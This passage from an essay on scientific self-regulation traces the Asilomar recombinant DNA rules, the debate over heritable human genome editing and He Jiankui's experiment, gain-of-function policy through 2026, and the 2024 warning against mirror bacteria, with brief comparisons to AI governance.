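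Under the summary statement, a biologist who wanted to copy random fragments of monkey DNA in *E. coli* needed a moderate-risk laboratory and bacteria with a demonstrably reduced ability to grow outside it. Nobody would know in advance what each fragment did, and according to the statement, DNA from warm-blooded vertebrates was more likely than other animal DNA to contain hidden viruses that could harm people. Once the biologist had fully characterised a fragment and found no sign of a cancer-causing virus, they could use ordinary vectors in a moderate-risk laboratory, or move to a low-risk one when safer hosts and vectors became available. A purified gene with a known, harmless function required only a low-risk laboratory and ordinary vectors from the start.

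A different source of DNA led to a different answer:

| DNA to be copied in bacteria | What the 1975 statement recommended |
|---|---|
| From bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Minimal-risk laboratory, unless the experiment posed a special hazard |
| From a frog or other cold-blooded vertebrate that makes no dangerous product | Low-risk laboratory, with the safest host and vector available |
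| Random fragments from a monkey or other warm-blooded vertebrate | Moderate-risk laboratory, with a weakened host and vector |
| From an animal virus, before detailed study | Moderate-risk laboratory, with a weakened host and vector |
| From a highly dangerous pathogen, or containing a toxin gene | Defer the experiment |

The scheme partly lifted the moratorium. Scientists could copy DNA from animal viruses if they took precautions, but experiments with toxin genes remained off limits. The monkey experiment, which the 1974 letter had only asked researchers to weigh carefully, now had specific requirements. Some of the permitted work had to wait because nobody had finished making the weakened bacteria. In December 1975, a workshop in La Jolla, California, concluded that some of these bacteria would be ready soon.

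### Why the rules were binding

The statement by 150 people was not binding. NIH had set up its advisory committee in October 1974, as Berg's letter had asked. According to NIH's *Chronology of Major Events Associated with Formulation of Policy*, the committee first met immediately after Asilomar and recommended using the conference's rules until it had written more detailed ones.

This took more than a year. David Hogness, who had signed the 1974 letter and worked with recombinant DNA himself, led the group that wrote the first draft. The committee turned this draft into proposed guidelines, and many people wrote letters criticizing them, mostly as too lax. A new group under Elizabeth Kutter revised the text, and in December 1975 the committee voted item by item on three competing versions. Outsiders could therefore check the committee's work even at this stage, although they had no vote.

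Fredrickson, by then director of NIH, released the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They still matched containment to risk but now used two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required laboratories with airlocks and showers. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that was unlikely to colonise the human bowel. EK2 required a genetically weakened strain of which, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required animal tests to confirm that survival rate.

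A litre of dense culture can contain about a trillion bacteria, so if all of it were spilled and one in 100 million survived, about 10,000 bacteria would remain. This helps explain why the guidelines combined weak bacteria with physical barriers, and why the summary statement had treated large cultures as riskier than small ones.

NIH (1976) put the guidelines into effect on the day it announced them, for its own laboratories and for everyone working under its grants and contracts. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research in the United States, so a laboratory that ignored the guidelines risked losing its funding. This made NIH an enforcement point, an actor that can make an agreed rule binding by withholding something researchers need. Other federal agencies then adopted the guidelines for the research they funded. The guidelines were not law, but an agency could enforce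 them against its grant-holders (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

Companies that paid for their own research were outside this arrangement, but Grace found that they followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities did. They had more money for safety equipment and strong reasons to comply, since an accident could have brought lawsuits and open defiance would have strengthened the case for legislation. But they never had to choose for long between the rules and a large profit, because NIH soon began to relax the rules. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence that companies will keep following voluntary rules when doing so remains expensive.

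Martin Rees, an astronomer who writes about catastrophic risks, suspects that scientists would find a consensus like Asilomar's harder to reach today because fields are larger and competition and commercial pressure are stronger. AI has a further difficulty because frontier developers pay for their own research, so no public funder has as much power over them as funders had over recombinant DNA researchers.

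### Cambridge, Congress and the relaxation of the rules

Even after the guidelines, some scientists wanted no recombinant DNA research at all for the foreseeable future. According to an essay in Nautilus, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned of the "awesome irreversibility" of releasing new forms of life, and another biochemist, Liebe Cavalieri, wanted the Nobel committee to announce that it would never give a prize for such work, though Berg won one in 1980.

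In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the local council banned recombinant DNA research for a time, then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists to oversee it. This showed that lay people could take part in decisions about laboratory safety, though they did so only after scientists and their funder had written the national rules. Elsewhere, opponents sought court orders against the experiments, and legislators drafted bills. Fredrickson writes of half a decade of "recriminations and anxiety".

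Congress considered several bills but passed none. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes this to divisions among members of Congress. Some wanted a strong law with penalties, while others trusted scientists to regulate themselves or preferred to leave the matter to local government. Fredrickson feared many conflicting local restrictions and worked to keep NIH in charge of the rules. According to Berg, the pressure also faded because people lost interest in a ban once they saw that the technology might make money.

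Meanwhile researchers gained experience with the new organisms, and little went wrong. They learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so their hybrids were less unusual than they had supposed. NIH made a major revision to its guidelines in December 1978 and then adjusted them about every three months for several years. Grace found that by 2015 they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research. The provision for revising the guidelines worked in this case, though Watson and Lederberg had reason to worry that precautions adopted without evidence would become permanent.

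From 1979 the NIH committee also had more members and a wider range of views, and by the 1990s it was dealing with gene therapy, which treats patients by altering their genes. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) records a proposal that July to abolish the committee. NIH received 71 written comments on the proposal from researchers, companies, patients' groups and others (NIH, 1997). The committee survived, and in 2015 Grace still listed it among the lasting results of Asilomar.

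### Whether Asilomar succeeded

Asilomar did well at reaching agreement. It produced a text that specified how researchers should handle particular experiments, and almost everyone present accepted its central principle. The participants agreed on a limit on conduct, but not on a finding about the danger. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes Berg recalling in 2015 that committee members privately thought the experiments "probably had little or no risk", although none could say the risk was zero.

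An outsider also can't infer much from the agreement about how large the risk was. Many participants had reason to play the danger down because they wanted to continue their experiments, but they also wanted to look careful to avoid outside regulation. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer noticed that researchers tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky. By Miller's standard, interests like these explain the agreement at least as well as shared knowledge does.

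The evidence on conduct is stronger. Scientists stopped the experiments named in the letter, and later did others under conditions they would not otherwise have chosen. Berg and the geneticist George Church consider better laboratory safety one of the most important results of Asilomar. It was useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous, because the same laboratories also handled ordinary bacteria and viruses.

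The outcome is harder to judge. Grace wrote her case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, to find out whether preparing for a new and poorly understood risk can work. She concludes that Asilomar probably did not avert the dangers it was meant to, because they turned out to be almost non-existent.

The scientists may still have been right to worry, since a precaution can be reasonable even when the harm never occurs, if it isn't too burdensome. Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks but had no data, and that caution was sensible. Grace found present-day scientists divided on whether their predecessors should have known better, and she doubts that hindsight makes them much better judges. But taken alone, Berg's defence would justify stopping almost any new research, since nobody can prove in advance that an experiment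 carries no risk. The defence is more convincing here because the moratorium was narrow, lasted seven months, and led to rules that NIH could relax.

Grace also considers what would have happened if the danger had been greater than the scientists supposed. The precautions would probably have helped somewhat, but less than people expected at the time, because the weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than its makers believed. The benefit of the precautions would also have depended on how severe the harm was. If organisms escape about once a month and safety rules halve the chance of an outbreak, the rules prevent half the harm when the organisms cause brief stomach aches, but only delay the disaster by about a month when one outbreak would destroy civilisation.

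In her other case, the scientists would have seen that the danger was great. They could have moved some experiments into stricter categories or deferred more of them. Grace is less sure that they would have stopped most of the field. They had shown only that they could give up a few experiments for a few months. A significant minority also held that nobody should ever restrict science, and many more had careers that depended on the work. If the evidence of danger had been suggestive but weak, they might well have given in to the pressure to continue.

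The political effects are just as uncertain. Berg believes that scientists earned public trust by raising the alarm themselves, and Grace thinks their restraint helped to avert federal regulation. But that trust did not prevent five years of conflict, and divisions in Congress and the hope of profit may have been enough on their own to stop a law. Improved laboratory practice is the least speculative gain. But David Baltimore, another organiser, thinks that fear of engineered weapons probably drew attention away from natural pathogens, which he still considered more promising as weapons decades later.

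Grace wrote in 2015 that recombinant DNA and AI both posed new risks that were hard to estimate, and that the worst mistakes might be too severe to learn from. But Asilomar dealt almost entirely with experiments that laboratories could already perform. Grace found no sign that it prepared for dangers fifteen or more years ahead, as much work on AI safety then tried to do. Asilomar is therefore a better precedent for agreeing on how to test or contain today's AI systems than for agreeing on systems that nobody has built.

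### What the organisers left off the agenda

The organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings from the agenda. Krimsky complains that they looked mainly at experiments the participants wanted to do, and ignored commercial uses and possible misuse. Critics also accuse them of leaving out experts in public health and the environment, who would have had less to gain from the research.

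The public had no say either, although it would have shared the risk. The 21 media representatives were there to report, so they could tell the public what scientists had decided but could not give it any part in the decision. Berg thinks their presence kept Asilomar from looking secretive, although the organisers proposed that nobody should copy or distribute their tape recordings of the discussions.

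In *Taking responsibility*, an essay for the fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's most important legacy is its approach to self-regulation. In the "near-mythic" version of the story, scientists take responsibility for governing themselves and so secure both public trust and the future benefits of their technology. In *Money and murder*, Cobb (2025) gives more weight to the rules, which he says are still in force in the United States and influential worldwide. Later researchers could adopt the practice of matching precautions to risk without accepting that the people who do the research should decide which risks to discuss.

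Berg and Baltimore reply that the meeting succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. That is probably largely why the participants could agree. They had less than four days and barely reached a common position on containment, and a debate about altering human beings would have raised moral disagreements that no containment scheme could resolve. The later experience of stem-cell researchers is also some evidence for this. Grace reports that they tried a process like Asilomar's and failed, apparently because the controversial issues in their field were not scientific.

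The reply does less to justify the choice of participants. Even the narrow question of containment involved a value judgement about how much risk laboratory staff and their neighbours should bear for the research, and molecular biologists had no special authority to make it. A few more infection specialists would also have suited the narrow agenda. The summary statement acknowledges that molecular biologists did not usually study whether laboratory bacteria could survive in nature, and would need help from people who did.

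Leaving out weapons is easier to defend, since governments were already dealing with them. One of the working groups did warn of military uses and recommended a ban by treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention, an agreement between states, came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting, which individual scientists had organised (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

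## Heritable human genome editing since 2015

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo, so the resulting child carries the change and can pass it on. In somatic editing, doctors alter some of an existing patient's cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change.

Scientists had discussed heritable editing for decades, but it became practical only after 2012, when Jennifer Doudna's laboratory in Berkeley showed how to use CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, to cut DNA at a chosen place. The method was cheap, and any competent molecular biologist could learn it. In January 2015 Doudna and other scientists, lawyers and ethicists met in Napa, California. They included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped organise the Asilomar meeting forty years earlier.

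The group published its advice as *A Prudent Path Forward* (Baltimore, Berg and colleagues, 2015). It wanted scientists to "strongly discourage" any attempt to make edited babies, even in countries where this might be legal, while they and governments discussed the consequences. It also recommended public forums, open research on how accurately CRISPR works, and a larger international meeting, since everyone at Napa came from the United States.

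In his 1974 letter, Berg had asked biologists to give up experiments they were about to do. The Napa group asked for less, because laboratory work could continue and hardly anyone was ready to start a pregnancy. Several of the authors disclosed that they had founded or advised gene-editing companies. The limit they proposed suited those companies well, though it was also sensible.

### Two conditions, and then ten criteria

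The US National Academies of Sciences and Medicine, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences hosted the larger meeting in Washington in December 2015, and Baltimore chaired the twelve-member organising committee. In its closing statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), the committee supported research on human embryos as long as nobody used the edited embryos to start a pregnancy. The committee wrote that it would be "irresponsible" to go further until researchers had resolved the relevant questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

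The committee found that no proposed use met these conditions and asked for regular reviews of the question. It also called on the academies to create a permanent international forum that would include patients, people with disabilities, faith leaders and the general public. The committee spoke only for itself, so the written agreement was among twelve people.

Fourteen months later, a committee of the two US academies concluded in *Human Genome Editing* (2017) that clinical trials "might be permitted" after much more research, and listed ten criteria for them. Among other things, the trials had to aim to prevent a serious disease, there had to be no reasonable alternative, and researchers had to be as open as patients' privacy allowed. The committee wanted broad public participation, but societal consensus was no longer a condition.

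Françoise Baylis, a bioethicist who had sat on the 2015 committee, objected in *Human germline genome editing* (2017) that the academies had dropped half of the 2015 framework "with nary a word". She doubted that most societies would accept the new committee's main reason for going ahead, which was that some couples at risk of passing on a disease want a healthy child who is genetically their own. She also noted that the public was now to be consulted mainly about enhancement, as if the use of editing against disease were already settled. Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, called the report a "green light" in the group's *New Human Gene Editing Report is "Unsettling and Disappointing"*. *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report* reports that the headline in *Science* referred to a yellow light and the one in Ars Technica to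 a green light.

The medical criteria were stricter than anything in the 2015 statement, and the committee thought some opponents might find them strict enough to rule out every trial. But the critics were right about the second condition, because continued division in society had been a reason to wait in 2015 and by 2017 was only a reason to keep consulting people.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019) gives the fullest account of what he did. In January 2017 he told a small meeting in California, which Doudna had helped organise, that it would be extremely irresponsible to create edited humans before solving CRISPR's safety problems. Five weeks later he applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethical approval to create edited humans.

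He Jiankui recruited couples in which the husband had HIV. Sperm washing, a routine procedure, already kept the virus from reaching the embryo. He wanted to protect the children from infection later in life by disabling CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. A first attempt at a pregnancy failed, but by April 2018 a woman was pregnant, and twin girls were born that October. According to his own data, one twin did not have the edit in both copies of the gene and so would not be protected. A third edited child was born to another couple.

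The news came out on 26 November 2018, just before the second international summit in Hong Kong, because a reporter at *MIT Technology Review* had found the project in a Chinese registry of clinical trials. Many people outside the study had known or suspected for much longer. Ryan Ferrell, the scientist's publicist, listed about sixty of them. Stephen Quake, the scientist's former supervisor at Stanford University, says he advised against the experiment and later urged him to get proper ethical approval. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of the scientist's companies, told him that the experiment put a child's health at risk for no real medical need. When Mello heard about the pregnancy, he wrote that he would "rather not be kept in the loop".

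In January 2018, Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who had helped write the 2017 report, spent up to 45 minutes telling He Jiankui why the plan was wrong. Porteus assumed he had talked him out of it, but the trial was already well under way. None of these men had an obvious place to report what they knew. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) proposes creating one. Such a mechanism might have worked in this case, since so many people had doubts before the births.

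At a dinner in Hong Kong, the bioethicist Alta Charo asked He Jiankui whether he understood the principles in the 2017 report and in a similar British one. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he answered. He had already cited the report to justify his work in his March 2017 ethics application, according to MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?*

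The claim is hard to take seriously, because there are ordinary ways to avoid HIV, he kept the trial secret, and the public had no say in it. But the report described terms such as "reasonable alternatives" and "serious disease" as "necessarily vague", and someone determined to go ahead could interpret them generously.

The historian Benjamin Hurlbut, who has also criticised Asilomar's model of self-regulation, thinks the academies share the blame because they did not draw a clear enough line. Richard Hynes, who also helped write the report, replies that nothing in it gave He Jiankui permission. Charo doubts that a call for a moratorium would have stopped him, and is probably right. The hospital maintains that its ethics committee never met and that the signatures on the approval seem to be forged, so there is no good evidence that the citation persuaded anyone. A flat ban would have helped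 somewhat by removing his excuse, but he was prepared to deceive people anyway.

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The South China Morning Post's *China's gene-editing 'Frankenstein' jailed for three years in modified baby case* reports that the court also found he had forged the ethics documents and tricked doctors into unknowingly implanting edited embryos.

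### Agreement without an enforcement point

Almost everyone in the field had agreed that nobody should attempt heritable genome editing yet, but the agreement did not stop He Jiankui. He had start-up funds from a Shenzhen talent programme and companies of his own, so no foreign academy could threaten his funding, whereas recombinant DNA researchers had depended on NIH for money. He also hoped the experiment would make him famous, and planned to announce it with a scientific paper and an exclusive news story.

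Only the hospital's ethics committee could have stopped He Jiankui, and he bypassed it with forged papers. A review body can enforce a rule only if its members know what they are being asked to approve.

The United States has a stronger restriction. Nobody may start a clinical trial of heritable genome editing without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and since December 2015 Congress has forbidden the agency to spend money on reviewing any application that involves heritably modified embryos. Companies therefore cannot legally begin a trial in the United States, but a determined one can go abroad. The New York fertility doctor John Zhang had already gone to Mexico to create a baby by mitochondrial transfer because the United States did not allow it. The technique gives an embryo healthy mitochondria, small structures with some DNA of their own, from a donor's egg. *Science*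 reports that He Jiankui also looked into "genetic medical tourism", with Thailand as a possible base.

Nobody is publicly known to have repeated his experiment. The agreement may be part of the reason, since it ensured that he met with condemnation instead of the acclaim he had hoped for. But his prison sentence, stricter Chinese rules and the crudeness of the technique explain this at least as well.

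### The argument over a moratorium

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned the experiment but did not call for a ban. They thought it was time to define a "translational pathway", the steps for moving heritable editing from the laboratory to the clinic. Victor Dzau, president of the US National Academy of Medicine, told NPR (2018) that an outright ban would cast a "huge dark cloud" over science that could do a great deal of good.

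In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries wrote in *Nature* asking governments to promise not to allow any heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, provided it first consulted others and made sure its own society broadly agreed. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* names some of the signatories. Berg, Baylis and the geneticist Eric Lander signed, but Baltimore and Doudna did not. All five had been on the 2015 committee. Doudna preferred strict regulation, and objected that a moratorium had no clear end and offered no route to responsible use.

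The people who agreed in 2015 that it was too early for heritable genome editing had therefore never agreed on what should happen next. Some saw the two conditions as a barrier that might be permanent, and others saw them as tasks to complete before going ahead.

A commission of the US National Academies and the Royal Society then worked on the list. Its report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), set out when a country might allow a first, very limited use, chiefly for couples with a serious genetic disease and few other ways to have a healthy child of their own. Wider social questions were outside the commission's remit. The academies had said that the whole framework would be subject to a societal consensus, according to Inside Precision Medicine's *U.S. Academies, U.K. Royal Society Launch Commission to Develop Germline Editing Framework*, but they did not assign anyone to find out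 whether one existed.

The organisers of a third summit, in London in March 2023, concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, called for a ten-year international ban. Their members develop somatic treatments and have good reason to fear another scandal. A ten-year ban has the advantage of a clear end date, but there is no particular reason to expect either of the 2015 conditions to hold by 2035.

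### New companies and better tools

Within months of that call, investors were backing companies that wanted to edit embryos. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three American start-ups with this aim, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. In June 2025 about a hundred people, including scientists, entrepreneurs and would-be parents, met in Berkeley to discuss the technology. Some wanted more intelligent children as well as healthier ones. The organisers aimed to bring investors and companies together, and the academies' conditions did not bind anyone there.

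Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that the company's scientists take stem cells from donated embryos and test which editing tools can correct the mutations behind inherited diseases. Tie hopes to persuade the public that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks. For now the company is doing laboratory research, which the 2015 committee explicitly supported. Using the embryos for a pregnancy would still be illegal in the United States.

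Standard CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, which in embryos can cause large unintended changes or even the loss of a whole chromosome. Base editing changes a single letter without cutting both strands. In June 2026, a team under Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported using base editing in early embryos and detecting no damage to the chromosomes. Hurt (2026), in *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*, explains that the team delivered the editor as a ready-made protein because the messenger RNA used previously was harming the embryos. More of the embryos survived as a result. Egli's team still calls clinical use "premature", and its paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

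Egli's was one of two such studies that summer. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) quotes Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who took no part in either study. Six years earlier, she said, she had thought editing embryos "was a non-starter", but she now thinks it might one day be possible for therapy. Hunt also reports that 70 countries prohibit heritable editing. If the work continues to go well, researchers may be able to meet the safety condition without any progress since 2015 on the other condition.

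### Who can declare a "broad societal consensus"?

The 2015 committee did not explain how anyone would measure a broad societal consensus or who would announce it, and did not make clear which society it meant. Its statement describes the human genome as "shared among all nations", which suggests that the whole world should agree, but the committee also accepted that each nation has final authority over what happens on its territory. Because the consensus had to be about a "proposed application", agreement on Huntington's disease would not have covered heart disease.

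One complaint is that such a condition amounts to a veto with no time limit. People disagree about the moral status of embryos for religious and philosophical reasons that no experiment will change. *Human genome editing*, a 2020 paper on preventing rogue experiments, points out that if consensus means agreement by everyone on everything, it may never come, and argues that this should not stop the process. A couple who carry a fatal mutation could wait all their lives because strangers objected. Opponents of heritable editing can reply that a society that cannot agree should leave things as they are, since the changes would be passed on to people who had no say.

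The opposite complaint is that the condition was empty. Nobody had the role of using it as a veto, and there was no way to show that it had been met or breached. The US academies could therefore leave it out in 2017 without claiming that public opinion had changed, and the 2020 commission could put it outside its remit. Baylis had hoped that the vagueness would lead people to work out together what the phrase meant, but the academies never organised that work on anything like the scale she had in mind.

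The record fits the second complaint better. Few scientists, if any, seem to have met the safety condition and been held back only by the lack of consensus. In the United States, the obstacle is a spending-bill provision that Congress could drop without asking whether society agrees. The FDA would then judge applications mainly on safety and efficacy. The Napa group foresaw this problem and warned that countries with such regulators would need another place to discuss the ethics.

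But a government could still make the veto real by writing the phrase into law without defining it. The lack of a definition also matters for AI, since the 2025 statement on superintelligence sets a similar condition for lifting a ban.

Britain handled mitochondrial transfer differently. Its fertility regulator and Parliament approved the technique in 2015, even though some people regard it as a form of heritable editing and not all of them accepted it. Everyone knew who was deciding, and for which country and procedure, and opponents who lost the vote could try to win the next one.

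## Dangerous pathogen research and mirror life

Biologists have argued since 2011 about whether anyone should make dangerous viruses spread more easily, since such experiments might start a pandemic, and they are still divided. But a December 2024 proposal that nobody should build bacteria from mirror-image molecules won wide support within months. Some of the same people took part in both debates, so the different outcomes probably have more to do with the research than with the personalities.

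### The bird flu studies

By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had separately made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but more than half of those known to have caught it had died. Work that gives a pathogen new abilities like this is called gain-of-function research. Scientists do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to develop vaccines and other countermeasures, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an article from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service.

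In December 2011 a US government advisory board on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the results without the full methods. The next month 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days so they could explain the benefits and governments could review their rules. The pause lasted a year. Meanwhile the board read revised manuscripts and changed its mind, though a third of the members who voted still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full. Both papers came out in 2012.

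In January 2013 the researchers ended the pause. Laboratories could restart wherever governments had settled the conditions for the work, but the US had not yet done so, and US-funded experiments remained on hold. The researchers had followed the example of the 1974 moratorium, but they never specified what finding would persuade them to give up the experiments permanently. They had mainly hoped to reassure their critics, many of whom remained unpersuaded.

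### Two statements and two estimates

In mid-2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention announced that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus on the NIH campus. That July a group of scientists and policy experts called the Cambridge Working Group asked researchers to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risks and benefits objectively and quantitatively. They suggested a modern version of the Asilomar process as a starting point. Within weeks another group, Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do such work safely and that it was essential for understanding disease. Each statement collected well over a hundred signatures, so outsiders could learn from them only that the experts disagreed.

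Scientists disagreed greatly about the risk. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby, both in the Cambridge Working Group, published an estimate in the journal *mBio* in 2014. They used records from American high-containment laboratories, which showed about two accidental infections for every 1,000 laboratory-years, and epidemic models, which gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infected worker would set off widespread transmission. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory works on such a virus. After accounting for how many people a pandemic might kill, they estimated an average of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

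Fouchier replied in the same journal in 2015. He calculated that someone in his laboratory would become infected and pass the infection to other people less than once in 33 billion years. That rate is at least three million times lower than the pandemic rate Lipsitch and Inglesby had estimated.

The gap comes mostly from the starting point. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the average record of many laboratories. Fouchier argued that this record did not apply to his, which had a specially built facility, highly trained and vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs and a plan to isolate anyone exposed, and he lowered his risk estimate for each safeguard. Five safeguards that each cut the risk tenfold cut it 100,000-fold together if they fail independently. But a worker who doesn't notice an exposure, or hides it, will neither take the drugs nor go into isolation, so two safeguards fail at once. Fouchier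 was right that an average can mislead about an unusually careful laboratory, but a figure of 33 billion years depends on assumptions about human error that no laboratory has existed long enough to check.

With estimates this far apart, there was little point in discussing whether the benefits justified the risk. Even if an escaped virus killed a billion people, the average by Fouchier's figure would be one death in 33 years, and almost any scientific gain would be worth that. On the other estimate, the research would have to save at least thousands of lives a year to justify the risk. Its supporters believed it could, because health officials would know which changes in wild viruses to watch for. Critics doubted that officials could use the information in time, and thought safer experiments could answer most of the same questions.

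People's opinions also tended to follow their work. Many defenders of the experiments were virologists whose own research was at stake. Epidemiologists and biosecurity experts were prominent among the critics, and they would have lost little if the research stopped. Physicists had faced a similar problem in 1999, when some of them calculated that the chance of a new particle collider destroying the Earth was at most 2 in 100 million, which they called a "safe and stringent upper bound". As AI Impacts recounts, the physicist Adrian Kent answered that this bound allowed for 120 deaths on average over ten years, and that nobody would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help settle the acceptable risk well in advance. The virologists and their critics began arguing about acceptable risk only after the viruses existed. Kent's proposal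 would also have been hard to follow, because the people who know most about how virology laboratories run usually work in them.

### US policy from 2014 to 2026

The US government restricted gain-of-function research while scientists were still arguing about it. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for such studies on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. It lifted the funding pause in December 2017, when the health department set up a panel to review such proposals before the department funded them. A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy.

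The replacement policy took more than fourteen months. It is dated 20 July 2026 and withdraws the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 (United States Government, 2026). NIH director Jay Bhattacharya described it as the first explicit prohibition of such work in the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

Earlier rules relied on lists of pathogens. The new rule covers any biological agent and names seven outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful, easier to spread, resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts. Federal agencies cannot fund research that seeks one of these outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of producing it, if the result could do serious damage to society. If the outcome is only a possibility, an independent body must review the project before an agency can pay for it. A scientist who studies how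 a microbe becomes resistant to a drug therefore has to predict whether resistance is a substantial risk or only a possibility, even though the experiment may be meant to find that out.

A researcher whose project unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report such a project can lose its grants and up to five years of federal life sciences funding. The independent body may audit a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is harmless.

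Scientists on both sides of the older dispute have criticised the policy. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news story in *Science*, quotes Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control, as warning that the policy could be too lenient or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it will discourage all research on infectious disease. In 2025 NIH had suspended 40 projects under the executive order. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics. Others used no pathogens and studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses. The American Society for Microbiology argues, in a statement reported by CIDRAP, that stopping such broad categories of research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

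Supporters of the policy have a good argument for giving the job of review to a new body. Under the earlier system, agencies largely reviewed research that they wanted to fund, and Bhattacharya wrote that the policy would end this. Members of the new body must have no conflicts of interest. They will include specialists in law enforcement, ethics and public health as well as microbiologists, which is close to what Kent proposed.

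As of early October 2026, the policy is only partly in effect. The government has until the second half of October to set up the review body, and agencies are due to issue detailed guidance in mid-November. The 2025 suspension stays in force until both are in place. The ban applies only to federal money. Universities that receive such money must report dangerous research they fund from other sources, but companies with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. A full ban would require an act of Congress.

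The US government has acquired strong means of enforcing rules on dangerous pathogen research, whereas nobody could make He Jiankui follow the agreement on heritable genome editing. But scientists still do not agree on what the pathogen rules should be, so a later administration could reverse the current policy as easily as this administration replaced the previous one. In August 2026 NIH (2026) also published a draft policy on all biological hazards, which would replace the recombinant DNA guidelines that came out of Asilomar, and asked for comments by 19 October.

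### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Every known organism makes its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and every molecule would have to change together, but scientists might one day build one. Chemists can already make fairly large mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA, and researchers are learning to assemble ordinary cells from lifeless parts.

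In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the ability to do so was at least a decade away. The group included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and several researchers who had long hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. Most of the group had at first doubted that the danger was serious. The signatories included the synthetic biologists George Church, John Glass and Craig Venter, two Nobel laureates, and Inglesby and David Relman from the Cambridge Working Group.

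They argue that mirror bacteria might evade the immune system, which recognises microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Experiments show that the body has trouble cutting up mirror proteins and does not reliably make antibodies against them. Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system usually clears them. It might fail to clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed their host. Because many species share the immune defences that have this weakness, the same bacterium might infect people, animals and plants.

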